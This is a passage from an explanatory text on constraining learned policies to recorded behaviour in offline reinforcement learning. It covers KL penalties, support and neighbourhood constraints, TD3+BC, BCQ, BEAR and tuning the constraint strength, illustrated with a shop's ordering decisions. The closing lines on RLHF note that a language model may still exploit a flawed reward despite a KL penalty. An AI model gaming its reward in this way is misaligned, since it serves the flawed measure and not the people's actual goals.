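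Neither placement guarantees sound value estimates. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, the learned values can still diverge even with a behaviour penalty on the policy. To address this, it adds a penalty on the gradient of the value function.

### The direction of the KL divergence

KL(π ‖ β) averages over the actions that the learned policy takes. It is large when the policy often does something that the reference rarely does. It is much smaller when the policy stops doing something that the reference does regularly. If the reference orders small 60% of the time, a policy that always orders small has a divergence of only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, even though it has dropped medium and large orders.

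KL(β ‖ π) averages over the reference's actions instead, so it penalises a policy for leaving out actions the reference takes. A policy that always places large orders has an infinite divergence in this direction because it gives zero probability to small and medium orders. But a policy that follows the clone in 80% of weeks and places double orders in the other 20% has a divergence of only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, even though its KL(π ‖ β) is infinite.

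The direction of the KL penalty can determine whether the policy ever places the double order. With the penalty λ KL(β ‖ π), setting the derivative to zero gives π(a) = λβ(a)/(ν − Q(a)) for the recorded order sizes, where ν is a constant no lower than the highest estimate. With λ = 1 and ν = 6, small, medium and large orders have probabilities 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03. The remaining 0.78 goes to the double order, which has probability zero under KL(π ‖ β).

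KL(β ‖ π) is easy to compute. It equals the behaviour-cloning loss up to a constant, so a developer can evaluate it on the log without fitting a separate clone. Computing KL(π ‖ β) usually requires an estimate of β for every action the policy might try. Mao and colleagues call KL(π ‖ β) the reverse KL and KL(β ‖ π) the forward KL.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the reference combines several habits and the policy can represent only one. In the earlier example, one manager orders nothing and the other orders 400 units. If the policy is a single bell curve, minimising KL(π ‖ β) tends to place it over one manager's orders. Minimising KL(β ‖ π) centres it near 200 and widens it to cover both, so its most likely orders are ones neither manager would place.

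### Why total variation is a poor limit

The *total variation distance* between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. A cap of 0.2 might seem sensible because it lets the policy act differently from the managers in at most one week out of five.

To maximise estimated profit, the program takes that fifth week's 0.2 of probability from small orders, which have the lowest value, and gives it all to the order with the highest value. If only the three recorded sizes are available, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If double orders are available, the double order gets the whole 0.2, although no manager ever placed one. The cap allows this because moving probability to a new action uses up no more of it than moving the same amount to a common one.

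Cohen and colleagues prove in general that a policy maximising reward under a total-variation limit raises an action's probability above the reference's only if that action is optimal for the reward. If the policy had raised the probability of a medium order, shifting a little of that increase to the best order would improve the expected reward without increasing the distance. The policy would therefore not have been the best one within the limit. The proof doesn't depend on any error in the reference, so it applies even when the reference copies the trusted person perfectly.

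This is bad when the reward is wrong, because the best-scoring behaviour may then be what the constraint is meant to prevent. If a double order would bankrupt the shop, a weekly cap of 0.2 leaves only an 11% chance of getting through ten weeks without one. The theorem's cap applies to the whole future run, which would hold the total chance of a double order to 0.2, but that is still a large chance of bankruptcy. If the reference gives a double order a probability of exactly zero, a finite KL(π ‖ β) keeps it at zero. A KL penalty can also raise the probability of actions that are good but not optimal. At λ = 2, for example, the probability of a medium order rises from 0.300 to 0.306.

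### The simplest version: squared error

For actions that are quantities, the simplest constraint to implement is the one in TD3+BC, a method that Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021. It takes TD3, an existing algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their values, and adds the squared-error cloning loss to the policy's objective:

maximise over π: the average over the log of Q(s, π(s)) − λ (π(s) − a)²

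Here π(s) is the single action the policy chooses at s, and a is the recorded action. The developer doesn't need a separate clone or a model of the managers' full range of behaviour.

Han and colleagues group the method with weighted cloning, while Mao and colleagues treat it as a constraint on densities, in the forward KL direction. The second view explains when the method works well. If the policy and the reference are Gaussians with the same fixed standard deviation σ, their KL divergence in either direction is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so squared error is a KL penalty up to a constant factor.

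Squared error puts only a finite penalty on any order, so a high enough value estimate can outweigh it. Squared error also has the same averaging fault as cloning, so it pulls the policy towards 200 when the managers order either 0 or 400.

### Staying within what the managers sometimes did

All of these penalties tie the policy to how often the managers took each action, which is a disadvantage if they often took the wrong one. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of records from a nearly random policy. A learned policy that stays close to it will also act almost at random, even if the records contain enough evidence to learn a good policy.

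Mao and colleagues quantify this limitation. If KL(π ‖ β) is at most κ and each reward lies between 0 and R, the policy's total discounted reward can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most R√(2κ)/(1 − γ)². The bound is loose. The shop's λ = 1 policy has a divergence of 0.33 nats, which would allow a gain of about 2.5 thousand in a single week, but the actual gain is 0.59. Still, the maximum gain approaches zero as κ does, however good the best recorded orders were.

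A *support constraint* limits which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them. Kumar and colleagues require π(a | s) to be zero wherever β(a | s) is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the shop may place a large order every week. The double order is excluded even if the clone gives it a probability of 0.001, so this constraint is stricter than the KL penalty on very rare actions and looser on the others. With a threshold of 0.2, large orders are excluded too, and the best remaining policy earns 1.5 thousand a week instead of 3.0.

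Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ γCδ/(1 − γ)² + b/(1 − γ)

δ is a bound on the average error that each round of value fitting adds, even when the policy picks the allowed action with the largest error. C measures how far the allowed policies can take the system from the recorded inputs, and b is the most that the restriction itself can cost in one step. Raising the threshold tends to lower C and raise b.

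#### BCQ

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced an early method of this kind, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). They had trained two copies of the same learning program on identical data from a simulated hopping robot. One copy chose the robot's actions, and the other learned only from the recordings. The second copy did much worse in every trial. Like any offline learner, it had no way to correct its overestimates.

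BCQ therefore asks the value model only about actions that resemble recorded ones:

1. A generative model, trained on the log, proposes n actions for the current input.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, to look for improvements nearby.
3. The value model scores the adjusted actions, and the policy takes the one with the highest score.

During training, BCQ keeps two value networks and gives extra weight to the lower of their estimates. This lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar inputs, where the two networks tend to disagree.

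With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ resembles plain cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary, unconstrained Q-learning. In the shop, with Φ = 0, the policy places a large order whenever at least one proposal is large, which happens in 10% of weeks for n = 1 and 65% for n = 10. BCQ therefore follows the managers' frequencies when there are few proposals but uses the whole range of their orders when there are many. This may explain why Mao and colleagues class it as a support constraint while Kumar and colleagues consider it close to cloning. A large n also makes the clone's errors more likely to appear among the proposals. If the generative model proposes a double order with probability 0.001, at least one appears in 1% of weeks for n = 10 but in 63% for n = 1,000.

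For a simplified version that uses a table of values instead of networks, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy when starting from any recorded input. The proof requires the log to contain whole runs and each action to have a fixed outcome, so that one record is enough to determine what an action does. The shop's actions don't have fixed outcomes, because the same order can be followed by a busy week or a quiet one.

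#### BEAR

Kumar and colleagues' own method, BEAR, compares a handful of actions drawn from the policy with a handful from the records. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which depends on a function k that is high when two actions are similar:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

The x's are recorded actions and the y's are the policy's actions. The MMD is small when actions from the two groups are about as similar to each other as actions within each group. BEAR trains the policy to maximise the lowest estimate from several value networks while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

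MMD compares whole distributions, but it acts as a limit on support when estimated from small samples, which contain little information about frequencies. In simulations, replacing one distribution with a uniform one over the same range changed the MMD between two small samples only slightly. The experiments in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* fit this explanation, since four or five samples worked slightly better than ten.

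BEAR limits the average discrepancy over recorded inputs, not the discrepancy at each one. Any averaged limit can allow large discrepancies at a few inputs. With an average KL limit of 0.1 nats, for example, the shop's policy could copy the clone in 96 weeks out of 100 and always order large in the other four, because the average would be only 4 × 2.30/100 = 0.09 nats. The policy would meet the limit even if those four weeks were the ones in which cash was short.

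#### One formula for several constraints

Han and colleagues connect weighted copying, KL penalties and support constraints. They reward the policy for a high value and for some randomness, and require its actions to be sufficiently likely under the clone on average. The optimal policy is then proportional to β(a | s)^k × exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets the weight on randomness and k depends on how strictly the requirement applies. With α = 1, the shop's three recorded order sizes receive these probabilities:

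| k | Form of constraint | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support constraint | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 1 | KL penalty | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Between a KL penalty and weighted copying | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

When k is 0, the formula ignores the managers' frequencies, so it no longer protects against the double order. Han and colleagues restore that protection by fitting the policy only to logged actions. When k is very large, the policy places a small order almost every week, because that was the managers' most common choice, and its orders vary even less than theirs did.

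### Allowing actions close to recorded ones

A support constraint needs an accurate estimate of what the managers might have done, which is hard to get when actions have many dimensions. Mao and colleagues avoid the estimate with a *neighbourhood constraint*, which allows any action within a fixed distance of an action recorded at the same input. If a manager ordered 400 kilos of rice and the distance is 20 kilos, the policy may order between 380 and 420 kilos.

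Mao and colleagues regard the support constraint as the least restrictive of the limits on actions and present their own constraint as an approximation to it. They prove that, with enough recorded actions at an input, the combined neighbourhoods match the support to within the radius. The number of recorded actions needed grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. Halving the radius roughly doubles it for a one-dimensional action but multiplies it by about 64 for a six-dimensional one. The theorem also concerns many actions recorded at the same input, whereas a log with finely measured inputs may have only one action for each.

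The ANQ algorithm varies the radius with the quality of the recorded action. It multiplies a base radius by exp(−αA), where A is the advantage and α sets how sensitive the radius is to it. With a base of 20 kilos and α = 1, an order with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of about 7 kilos, and one with an advantage of −1 gets about 54. The policy therefore stays near good decisions and searches more widely around bad ones. ANQ looks for the best action in each neighbourhood, estimates values from the better results, and trains the policy by weighted copying of the improved actions.

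The method relies on similar actions having similar effects. Mao and colleagues' result on how far the inputs can drift assumes that the probabilities of the next input change smoothly with the action. A supplier who closes the account over any order above 410 kilos breaks this assumption. The policy may then order 415 kilos because that is close to 400, even though the larger order would close the account.

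### Limiting where the policy goes

The loosest form constrains only which inputs the policy's actions lead to. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow any action that leads to an input in the records, even if nobody took that action. Suppose two recorded routes through a maze pass through neighbouring squares but never meet. A policy limited to recorded actions would have to stay on the route it started, but this constraint lets it step across and combine the better parts of both.

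They call an input s′ *reachable* from s if some action is certain to lead from s to s′. Their method learns a value Q(s, s′) for moving from one input to another. Each update uses

r(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, s″)

where the maximum covers only inputs s″ that are in the records and reachable from s′. The policy picks the best permitted next input, and a separate model finds an action that leads there. An action that leads outside the recorded inputs is forbidden, even if it is common elsewhere in the log.

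Hepburn and colleagues prove that, when every action has a fixed outcome, this policy is never worse than the one from the table-based version of BCQ. It also needs less data. For example, with 100 inputs and four actions, full coverage takes 100 recorded inputs instead of 400 input-action pairs. Their practical algorithm, StaCQ, uses learned models to estimate which recorded inputs are reachable and keeps the policy close to the best of them.

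The guarantee does not extend to the shop, because next week's input includes demand, and no order makes a particular level of demand certain.

Ignoring the action is also a problem when the action affects the reward directly. Hepburn and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the inputs before and after the action. Suppose the shop can restore its shelves to a familiar level with either a normal delivery or an express one at triple the price. If cash isn't part of the input, the method treats the two as equally good. Limiting the policy to recorded actions would exclude express deliveries if no manager had used them.

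### Matching the form to the records

If the records come from one expert who acts in much the same way each time, a tight constraint is appropriate. Plain cloning or weighted copying is a sensible start, and squared error is adequate if the expert has one typical action at each input. Such records contain few mistakes that could teach the value model what to avoid. Mao and colleagues also note that expert actions tend to cluster narrowly, so even a modest departure leads the policy to actions the records don't cover. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments with pure expert data, plain cloning did better than BCQ.

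When records vary in quality, a support constraint or adaptive neighbourhoods let the policy use good decisions that were rare. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's MMD limit with a KL limit, it performed worse on mediocre data, even after they tuned the KL version by hand. That comparison covered two simulated robots, so it is weak evidence about shops.

The choice also depends on why the owner wants a constraint. A support constraint protects mainly against bad estimates for unfamiliar actions. It lets the policy place large orders every week, although the managers did so in only 10% of weeks, perhaps because they were being careful with cash. If the owner distrusts the profit formula itself, a penalty on KL(π ‖ β) is safer, because it discourages the policy from using a rare action often.

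When the records contain several distinct ways of acting, squared error is unsuitable, and so is any policy that can represent only one typical action. A better choice is a clone that can represent separate habits, combined with either a penalty on KL(π ‖ β) or BCQ's method of choosing among proposals. Small neighbourhoods also work in principle, since they exclude the order of 200 that neither manager would place. Direct evidence is thin. BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator when Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on what they call noisy and multi-modal demonstrations, but they made these by adding random actions and noise to a single expert's behaviour, not by combining two experts with incompatible plans.

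## Setting how tightly the policy is held

The constraint strength λ determines how large an estimated gain has to be before the shop departs from its managers' habits. By the earlier formula, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to β(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). At λ = 1 the products for small, medium and large orders are 0.6 × e^1 = 1.631, 0.3 × e^1.5 = 1.345 and 0.1 × e^3 = 2.009. Dividing by their sum, 4.984, gives probabilities of 0.327, 0.270 and 0.403. At λ = 5 the estimates count for a fifth as much, so the products are 0.733, 0.405 and 0.182. The probabilities are then 0.555, 0.307 and 0.138, which are closer to the managers' own 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

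Estimated profit rises from 1.35 thousand a week under the managers to 1.43 at λ = 5 and 1.94 at λ = 1. Suppose the model is wrong about large orders, and they actually earn nothing because the surplus spoils. The managers would then earn 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the learned policies would earn less because they place large orders more often.

| Policy | Small | Medium | Large | Divergence from the clone (nats) | Estimated profit | True profit if large orders earn 0 |
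|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| λ = 5 | 0.555 | 0.307 | 0.138 | 0.008 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| λ = 1 | 0.327 | 0.270 | 0.403 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 0.73 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.794 | 1.37 | 2.65 | 0.27 |
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0 |

The tighter policy gains less when the estimate is right and loses less when it is wrong. Compared with past behaviour, the shop would gain 0.59 or lose 0.32 at λ = 1, and gain 0.08 or lose 0.03 at λ = 5. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same dilemma for offline methods in general. A constraint that is too tight repeats the faults of past behaviour, and one that is too loose allows unfamiliar actions again, along with the errors in their estimated values.

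Expected profit alone rarely justifies an intermediate setting. If the owner's best guess is that a large order earns more than about 1.3 thousand, always ordering large has the highest expected profit of the five rows. If the guess is below about 0.9 thousand, past behaviour has the highest. An intermediate setting has the highest only when the guess falls between those figures. Intermediate settings make more sense for an owner who suspects an error of unknown size and wants to limit the damage.

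The divergence is a poor guide to how much a policy gains. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 5 cuts the estimated gain about sevenfold but the divergence about fortyfold. When λ is large, the gain is roughly the variance of the estimates under the clone divided by λ, while the divergence is roughly half that variance divided by λ², so a policy can improve noticeably even when its divergence is very small.

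### A coefficient that follows the size of the rewards

The numbers above depend on the unit used to record profit. If the shop recorded it in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, every estimate would be 1,000 times larger. The policy at λ = 1 would then order large almost every week, and the owner would need λ = 1,000 to get the old policy back. A value of λ that works for one task is therefore meaningless for another until their rewards are on a common scale.

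TD3+BC, the squared-error method described earlier, does this automatically. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put their coefficient on the value estimate instead of the penalty and set it to

α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the records)

with α = 2.5. In the notation used here, where λ multiplies the penalty, this amounts to λ = average |Q| / 2.5. If all rewards grow a thousandfold, so does λ, and the balance stays the same. The program estimates the average on each small batch of training data and treats it as a constant when it adjusts the policy. Readers comparing papers need to check the convention, because a larger coefficient in Fujimoto and Gu's formula, as in that of Dong and colleagues, means a looser constraint.

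The rule corrects for the size of the estimates but not for how much they differ between actions. The shop's average estimate over the log is 1.35, which gives λ = 0.54. If the profit figure also included 10 thousand a week in rent from the flat upstairs, the average would be 11.35 and λ would rise to 4.54, making the constraint more than eight times tighter, even though the rent does not affect which order is best.

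Fujimoto and Gu varied α and found practically no difference for values between 2 and 3. Scores began to fall on some tasks at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the value estimate dominates. In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) varied the weight on the cloning term and measured both the score and the policy's distance from the recorded actions. As they lowered the weight, the distance grew steadily, while the score first improved and then declined.

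The decline occurs because common neural networks continue a trend in a straight line beyond their data, so if value rises towards the edge of the recorded actions, the estimate keeps rising past it. The double order in the shop is an example. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares recorded actions with those that have the highest estimated value when the choice is unconstrained. For a simulated hopping robot, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the maximum possible size, and the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95. On three other datasets, the average rose from between 0.81 and 0.84 to 0.98 or 0.99. The paper's remedy, PARS, trains the value function to give very low values to impossible actions far outside the allowed range. This bends the trend downwards and reduces how much the policy needs to be constrained.

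### Results on records of different quality

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a collection of standard datasets for offline learning, using three simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. "Medium" records come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" records contain everything such a policy did while learning. The published scores, averaged over the three robots, are as follows.

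| Records | Plain cloning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Medium-replay | 20.9 | 33.3 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 56.4 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 107.9 |

TD3+BC improves most on cloning when the records mix mediocre behaviour with better decisions. Random records contain little worth keeping, so neither method does well on them. On expert records, almost all of the advantage comes from one robot, Walker2d, on which cloning scored 56.0 with large variation between training runs. On the other two robots, TD3+BC scored 105.7 and 112.2, compared with 105.2 and 111.5 for cloning.

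*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline, and the teaching text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it to introduce the trade-off. Its scores still deserve some caution. Fujimoto and Gu found that all the offline methods they examined, including their own, produced policies whose results varied widely from one episode to the next, so a good average could hide some very bad runs. The benchmark also scores each policy by the same reward it was trained to maximise, so the results show how well the constraint handles errors in the value estimates, but not how well it handles a reward that leaves something out.

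### Why a cloning term keeps the policy short of the best action

Suppose that the best rice order is 500 kilos, the managers always ordered 400, and the estimated value falls with the square of the distance from 500. A policy with a squared-error penalty then maximises

−(a − 500)² − λ(a − 400)²

The maximum is at a = (500 + 400λ)/(1 + λ), which is 450 kilos at λ = 1 and about 491 at λ = 0.1. Any penalty above zero keeps the policy below 500 kilos, even with perfect estimates and unlimited training.

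*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this in general. At the best action the value is flat, but the cloning penalty still slopes because the recorded action lies elsewhere. A small move towards the recorded action therefore reduces the penalty while barely lowering the value, so training can't settle at the best action. The paper extends the argument to KL penalties and weighted copying. In its small experiment, where the best action is (0, 0) and the recorded actions centre on (2, 2), all three kinds of constraint ended at a compromise, although weighted copying came closest to the best action.

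The proof assumes that the value levels off at the best action. If the best order is the most that the stockroom can hold, value may still be rising at that limit, and a weak penalty may not stop the policy from reaching it. The proof also compares the policy with the truly best action, but when the estimates are wrong, the same pull towards the records protects the shop.

The proposed remedy, proximal action replacement (PAR), changes what the policy has to imitate:

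1. For each recorded decision, the program works out in which direction the estimated value rises fastest from the policy's current action.
2. It compares two possible targets, which are the recorded action and the action of a slowly updated copy of the policy.
3. The policy imitates whichever target lies more nearly in that direction.
4. If the target comes from the copy, the program gives it less weight the more its estimated value differs from the usual value at that input, measured against a learned estimate of the normal spread.

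PAR starts halfway through training, once the policy has learned to act plausibly. Added to TD3+BC, it raised the average score on nine D4RL datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. On one of them, the hopping robot's medium-replay dataset, the score rose from 60.9 to 101.4. Leaving out recorded actions that pointed the wrong way gave an average of only 78.7, so the new targets account for most of the improvement. Without the weighting in step 4, the average dropped to 74.3, slightly below ordinary TD3+BC.

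The gains are substantial, but the researchers chose the temperature that controls the weighting separately for each kind of record. The owner of a new log would have to choose it without a benchmark to check against. The method also depends on the value estimates to determine when to stop imitating the managers. In the shop, the estimate of 3.0 for large orders would affect both what the policy is optimised for and what it imitates.

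Liu and colleagues attribute the ceiling to a fixed reference policy. Their method starts from a policy trained with an ordinary constraint, then uses a slowly moving average of its earlier versions as the reference. They prove that, under their assumptions, the reference improves almost without interruption. They report the best results among policy-constraint methods on D4RL's simulated robots, mainly on non-expert records.

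A moving reference loosens the constraint even if λ stays the same. Suppose the shop trains a policy at λ = 5, makes the result the new reference, and repeats this with the same estimates. The exponents add, so after five rounds the policy is proportional to β(a | s) exp(5Q/5), which is the λ = 1 policy. Each step is small, and somebody who checks only the steps won't notice how far the policy has moved from the managers' decisions, so it is worth keeping the original clone and measuring the distance from that too.

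### When reward-seeking beats plain cloning

An owner with good records may wonder whether to bother with rewards at all, since cloning is the limit of an infinitely tight constraint. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two in theory and in experiments. Their theory assumes that a whole run earns at most 1 in total, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, they bound the shortfall from the best policy by

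cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

H is the effective horizon, |S| the number of possible inputs and N the number of recorded decisions. C* is the largest ratio of how often the best policy makes a particular decision to how often that decision appears in the records. It equals 1 when the records come from the best policy. The first term for cloning doesn't contain N, so recording more decisions doesn't reduce it. With H = 100 and C* = 1.01, it is 0.5, half of the most that a run can earn. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as N grows.

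When C* is exactly 1, cloning is about as good as any method can be in the worst case. The remaining errors come from inputs that the log never covered, and rewards recorded elsewhere don't help there unless the learner can generalise. Kumar and colleagues find that reward-seeking can still beat cloning on expert records if the starting conditions change between recording and use, or if only a few inputs are *critical*, meaning that few actions are acceptable there. In most weeks the shop would be fine with any sensible order, but in the week when the bank reviews its overdraft it has to place a small one. A learner that uses rewards can find out which weeks allow many different orders, whereas a clone tries to copy every order equally closely.

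Their most surprising result concerns records in which an expert sometimes makes mistakes and recovers, so the data include what happens after a mistake. With suitable coverage, the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning on these records grows with √H, where H is the horizon, compared with H for cloning the same amount of perfect data. Lengthening the horizon from 25 to 100 therefore doubles the first shortfall and quadruples the second. Rewards also help when no single recorded run is good but parts of several runs can be joined into a good one.

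The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that the records don't support. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, CQL trained on noisy records succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time, while cloning trained on expert records succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. When both methods used expert records, CQL without careful tuning did about as well as cloning or worse. After tuning that used only the records, CQL beat cloning on the same three tasks by 9 to 32 percentage points, but it still did worse on human demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door, at 79.1% against 86.3%. Because CQL acts on the value estimates, the experiments support offline reinforcement learning in general more than any particular behaviour constraint.

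More recent robot experiments show the same pattern, with smaller differences. Mei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement*, trained large robot policies on 200 expert demonstrations and 100 runs by an earlier policy for each task, some of which failed. On five simulated household tasks, cloning everything succeeded in 31.0% of trials and cloning only the successful runs in 31.6%. The averages were close, but each method did better on different tasks. Cloning everything never succeeded at spraying the fruit trees, while the filtered version did so in 14% of trials. However, cloning everything succeeded at cooking hot dogs in 65% of trials, against 46% for the filtered version, apparently because failed runs contained useful stretches.

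An offline method with a separate value model reached 39.0%, and Mei and colleagues' own method, ForesightFlow, reached 39.6%. ForesightFlow's policy proposes several action sequences, each with a forecast of its success, and the robot carries out the most promising one. Training gives more weight to successful actions, but the forecasts are trained on successes and failures equally because they otherwise become overconfident. With only one proposal, ForesightFlow reached 34.6%, so choosing among several added five percentage points. On physical robots, filtered cloning succeeded in 24.6% of trials, the separate value model in 32.6% and ForesightFlow in 35.4%.

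The choice of offline method matters as much as the decision to use rewards. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares methods on tasks that include mazes where the learner must join parts of different runs. TD3+BC scored an average of 0.2 on these mazes, and adding PAR raised this only to 2.0. Implicit Q-learning, which fits its values using only recorded actions and then copies the better ones more often, scored 57.1. Records that suit reward-seeking are therefore not enough if the constraint ties every decision to the recorded action.

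### Different strengths for different inputs

*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) argues against constraining the policy with the same strength in every situation, using driving as an example. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so the policy should stay close to what people do there. But drivers merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them dangerous, so the policy should be free to pick out the best drivers' behaviour, even if most drivers behave differently.

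The paper demonstrates the problem in a maze of narrow corridors and wide rooms. In the recorded behaviour, the agent moves purposefully through the corridors, where a wrong step hits a wall, and wanders almost at random in the rooms. The learned policy wandered too and never reached the goal when the constraint was tight, and it hit the corridor walls when the constraint was loose. The paper also proves more generally that when how far the policy must depart from past behaviour varies greatly between inputs, even the best single constraint strength allows only a limited improvement at a given level of safety.

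The shop has the same problem if, when cash is short, its managers order small in 99% of weeks and large in the other 1%. With the same profit estimates as before, the λ = 1 policy orders large in 6.9% of those weeks. Raising λ to 5 reduces this to 1.5%, but it also reduces the estimated gain in ordinary weeks from 0.59 to 0.08. Using λ = 5 when cash is short and λ = 1 in ordinary weeks avoids most of the risk and keeps the gain.

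The paper modifies CQL so that the strength of the constraint can vary without being set by hand. An extra model identifies actions that are common in the records but have poor results, and training lowers the values of those actions as well as the values of the policy's own choices. The policy can then move away from common bad actions where the records also show better ones, but stays close to the recorded actions where they agree. The paper reports improvements on Atari games, navigation and robot manipulation. It also finds that the level of agreement varies little within the usual D4RL datasets, which may be why a single strength does so well on them.

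SSAR, a 2025 method that also adapts the constraint's strength to each input, averages 89.1 on the nine datasets where TD3+BC averages 75.3, according to the paper on action replacement. The two methods may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of adaptation alone.

Disagreement in the records does not always mean that the policy has room to choose. In the earlier example of unrecorded phone calls about festivals, the managers' orders look inconsistent only because the log leaves out the reason. A program that loosened the constraint in those weeks would treat well-informed decisions as noise. The owner should ask the managers why their past actions varied before relying on that variation.

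### Loosening the constraint as live results arrive

Once a policy is in use, its results can be used to correct the estimates that made the constraint necessary. At λ = 5 the shop places about seven large orders a year. If the profit from such orders has a standard deviation of 2 thousand, the average of seven has a standard error of about 0.76 thousand. One year of orders is therefore enough to distinguish a value of 3.0 from 0, but not reliably from 2.0.

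Suppose the results show that large orders earn nothing. With the corrected estimate, the λ = 1 policy orders large in only 3% of weeks and earns 1.19 thousand, more than the managers' 1.05 thousand. Before the correction, this looser setting would have cost the shop 0.32 thousand a week.

Removing the constraint all at once is risky because the policy then encounters inputs and tries actions for which most value estimates are still untested, and performance can drop sharply before it improves. Developers therefore often reduce the weight on the cloning term gradually, either by a fixed factor at each step or according to how well the policy is performing. PARS makes a related change in how it estimates value. It keeps several value estimates and trains the policy on the lowest of them while it has only recorded data. During live training, it uses the average of a few so that caution doesn't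 prevent the policy from exploring.

It is safer for the shop to loosen the policy based on evidence than on a fixed schedule. A quiet year with two large orders provides little evidence about large orders, and results under ordinary demand don't justify a looser policy during a festival.

### Driving with imitation and a simple reward

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the self-driving company Waymo, combines a cloning term with a reward, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Its objective adds the log-probability of the human drivers' actions, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the value learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The reward penalises only collisions and leaving the road. The policy learns the other qualities of acceptable driving by imitation, because they would be hard to write down as a formula.

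The test scenes were grouped by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which the records covered thoroughly. In the most difficult scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. This fits the argument about critical inputs, since rare dangerous scenes add little to an average cloning loss but a lot to a collision penalty. The combined policy could also practise in simulation, so its advantage doesn't show what the same objective would achieve from records alone. The tests were also run in simulation.

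### Diplomacy, where human habits are part of the problem

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but have to cooperate to make progress. In the version without messages, they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned this version entirely by playing against itself. Its style of play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, because its moves made sense only among players who shared its conventions.

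*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor called Diplodocus. The researchers first cloned human play. During training and planning, each simulated player maximised its expected score minus λ times its policy's KL divergence from the clone. They drew λ from a range of values so the agent prepared for opponents who follow human habits closely and for those who calculate more.

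Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating, which estimates strength from game results. Besides limiting the damage from bad estimates, the constraint kept the agent near human play, which made it easier to predict how people would respond to a move and therefore what the move was worth. This benefit would probably be smaller in a game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nobody has to cooperate.

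### The KL term in language-model training

A language model's action is its next token, a word or part of a word. Developers usually train the model first on human text and on demonstrations of good answers, which is behaviour cloning, and then train it further with a reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a learned model of human preferences as the reward and subtracted

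λ ln [π(answer | prompt) / β(answer | prompt)]

with the model trained on demonstrations as β and λ = 0.02. The coefficient looks tiny, but the logarithm adds up over all the tokens of an answer. If training has made a long answer e^50 times more likely than it was under the reference, the penalty is 1 point of reward.

This training had made the models worse at some standard language tasks, and mixing in some of the original training text worked better as a remedy than strengthening the penalty. Raising λ to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, lowered the reward and did not fully restore performance on those tasks. Even with a KL penalty, the model may still exploit a flawed reward.

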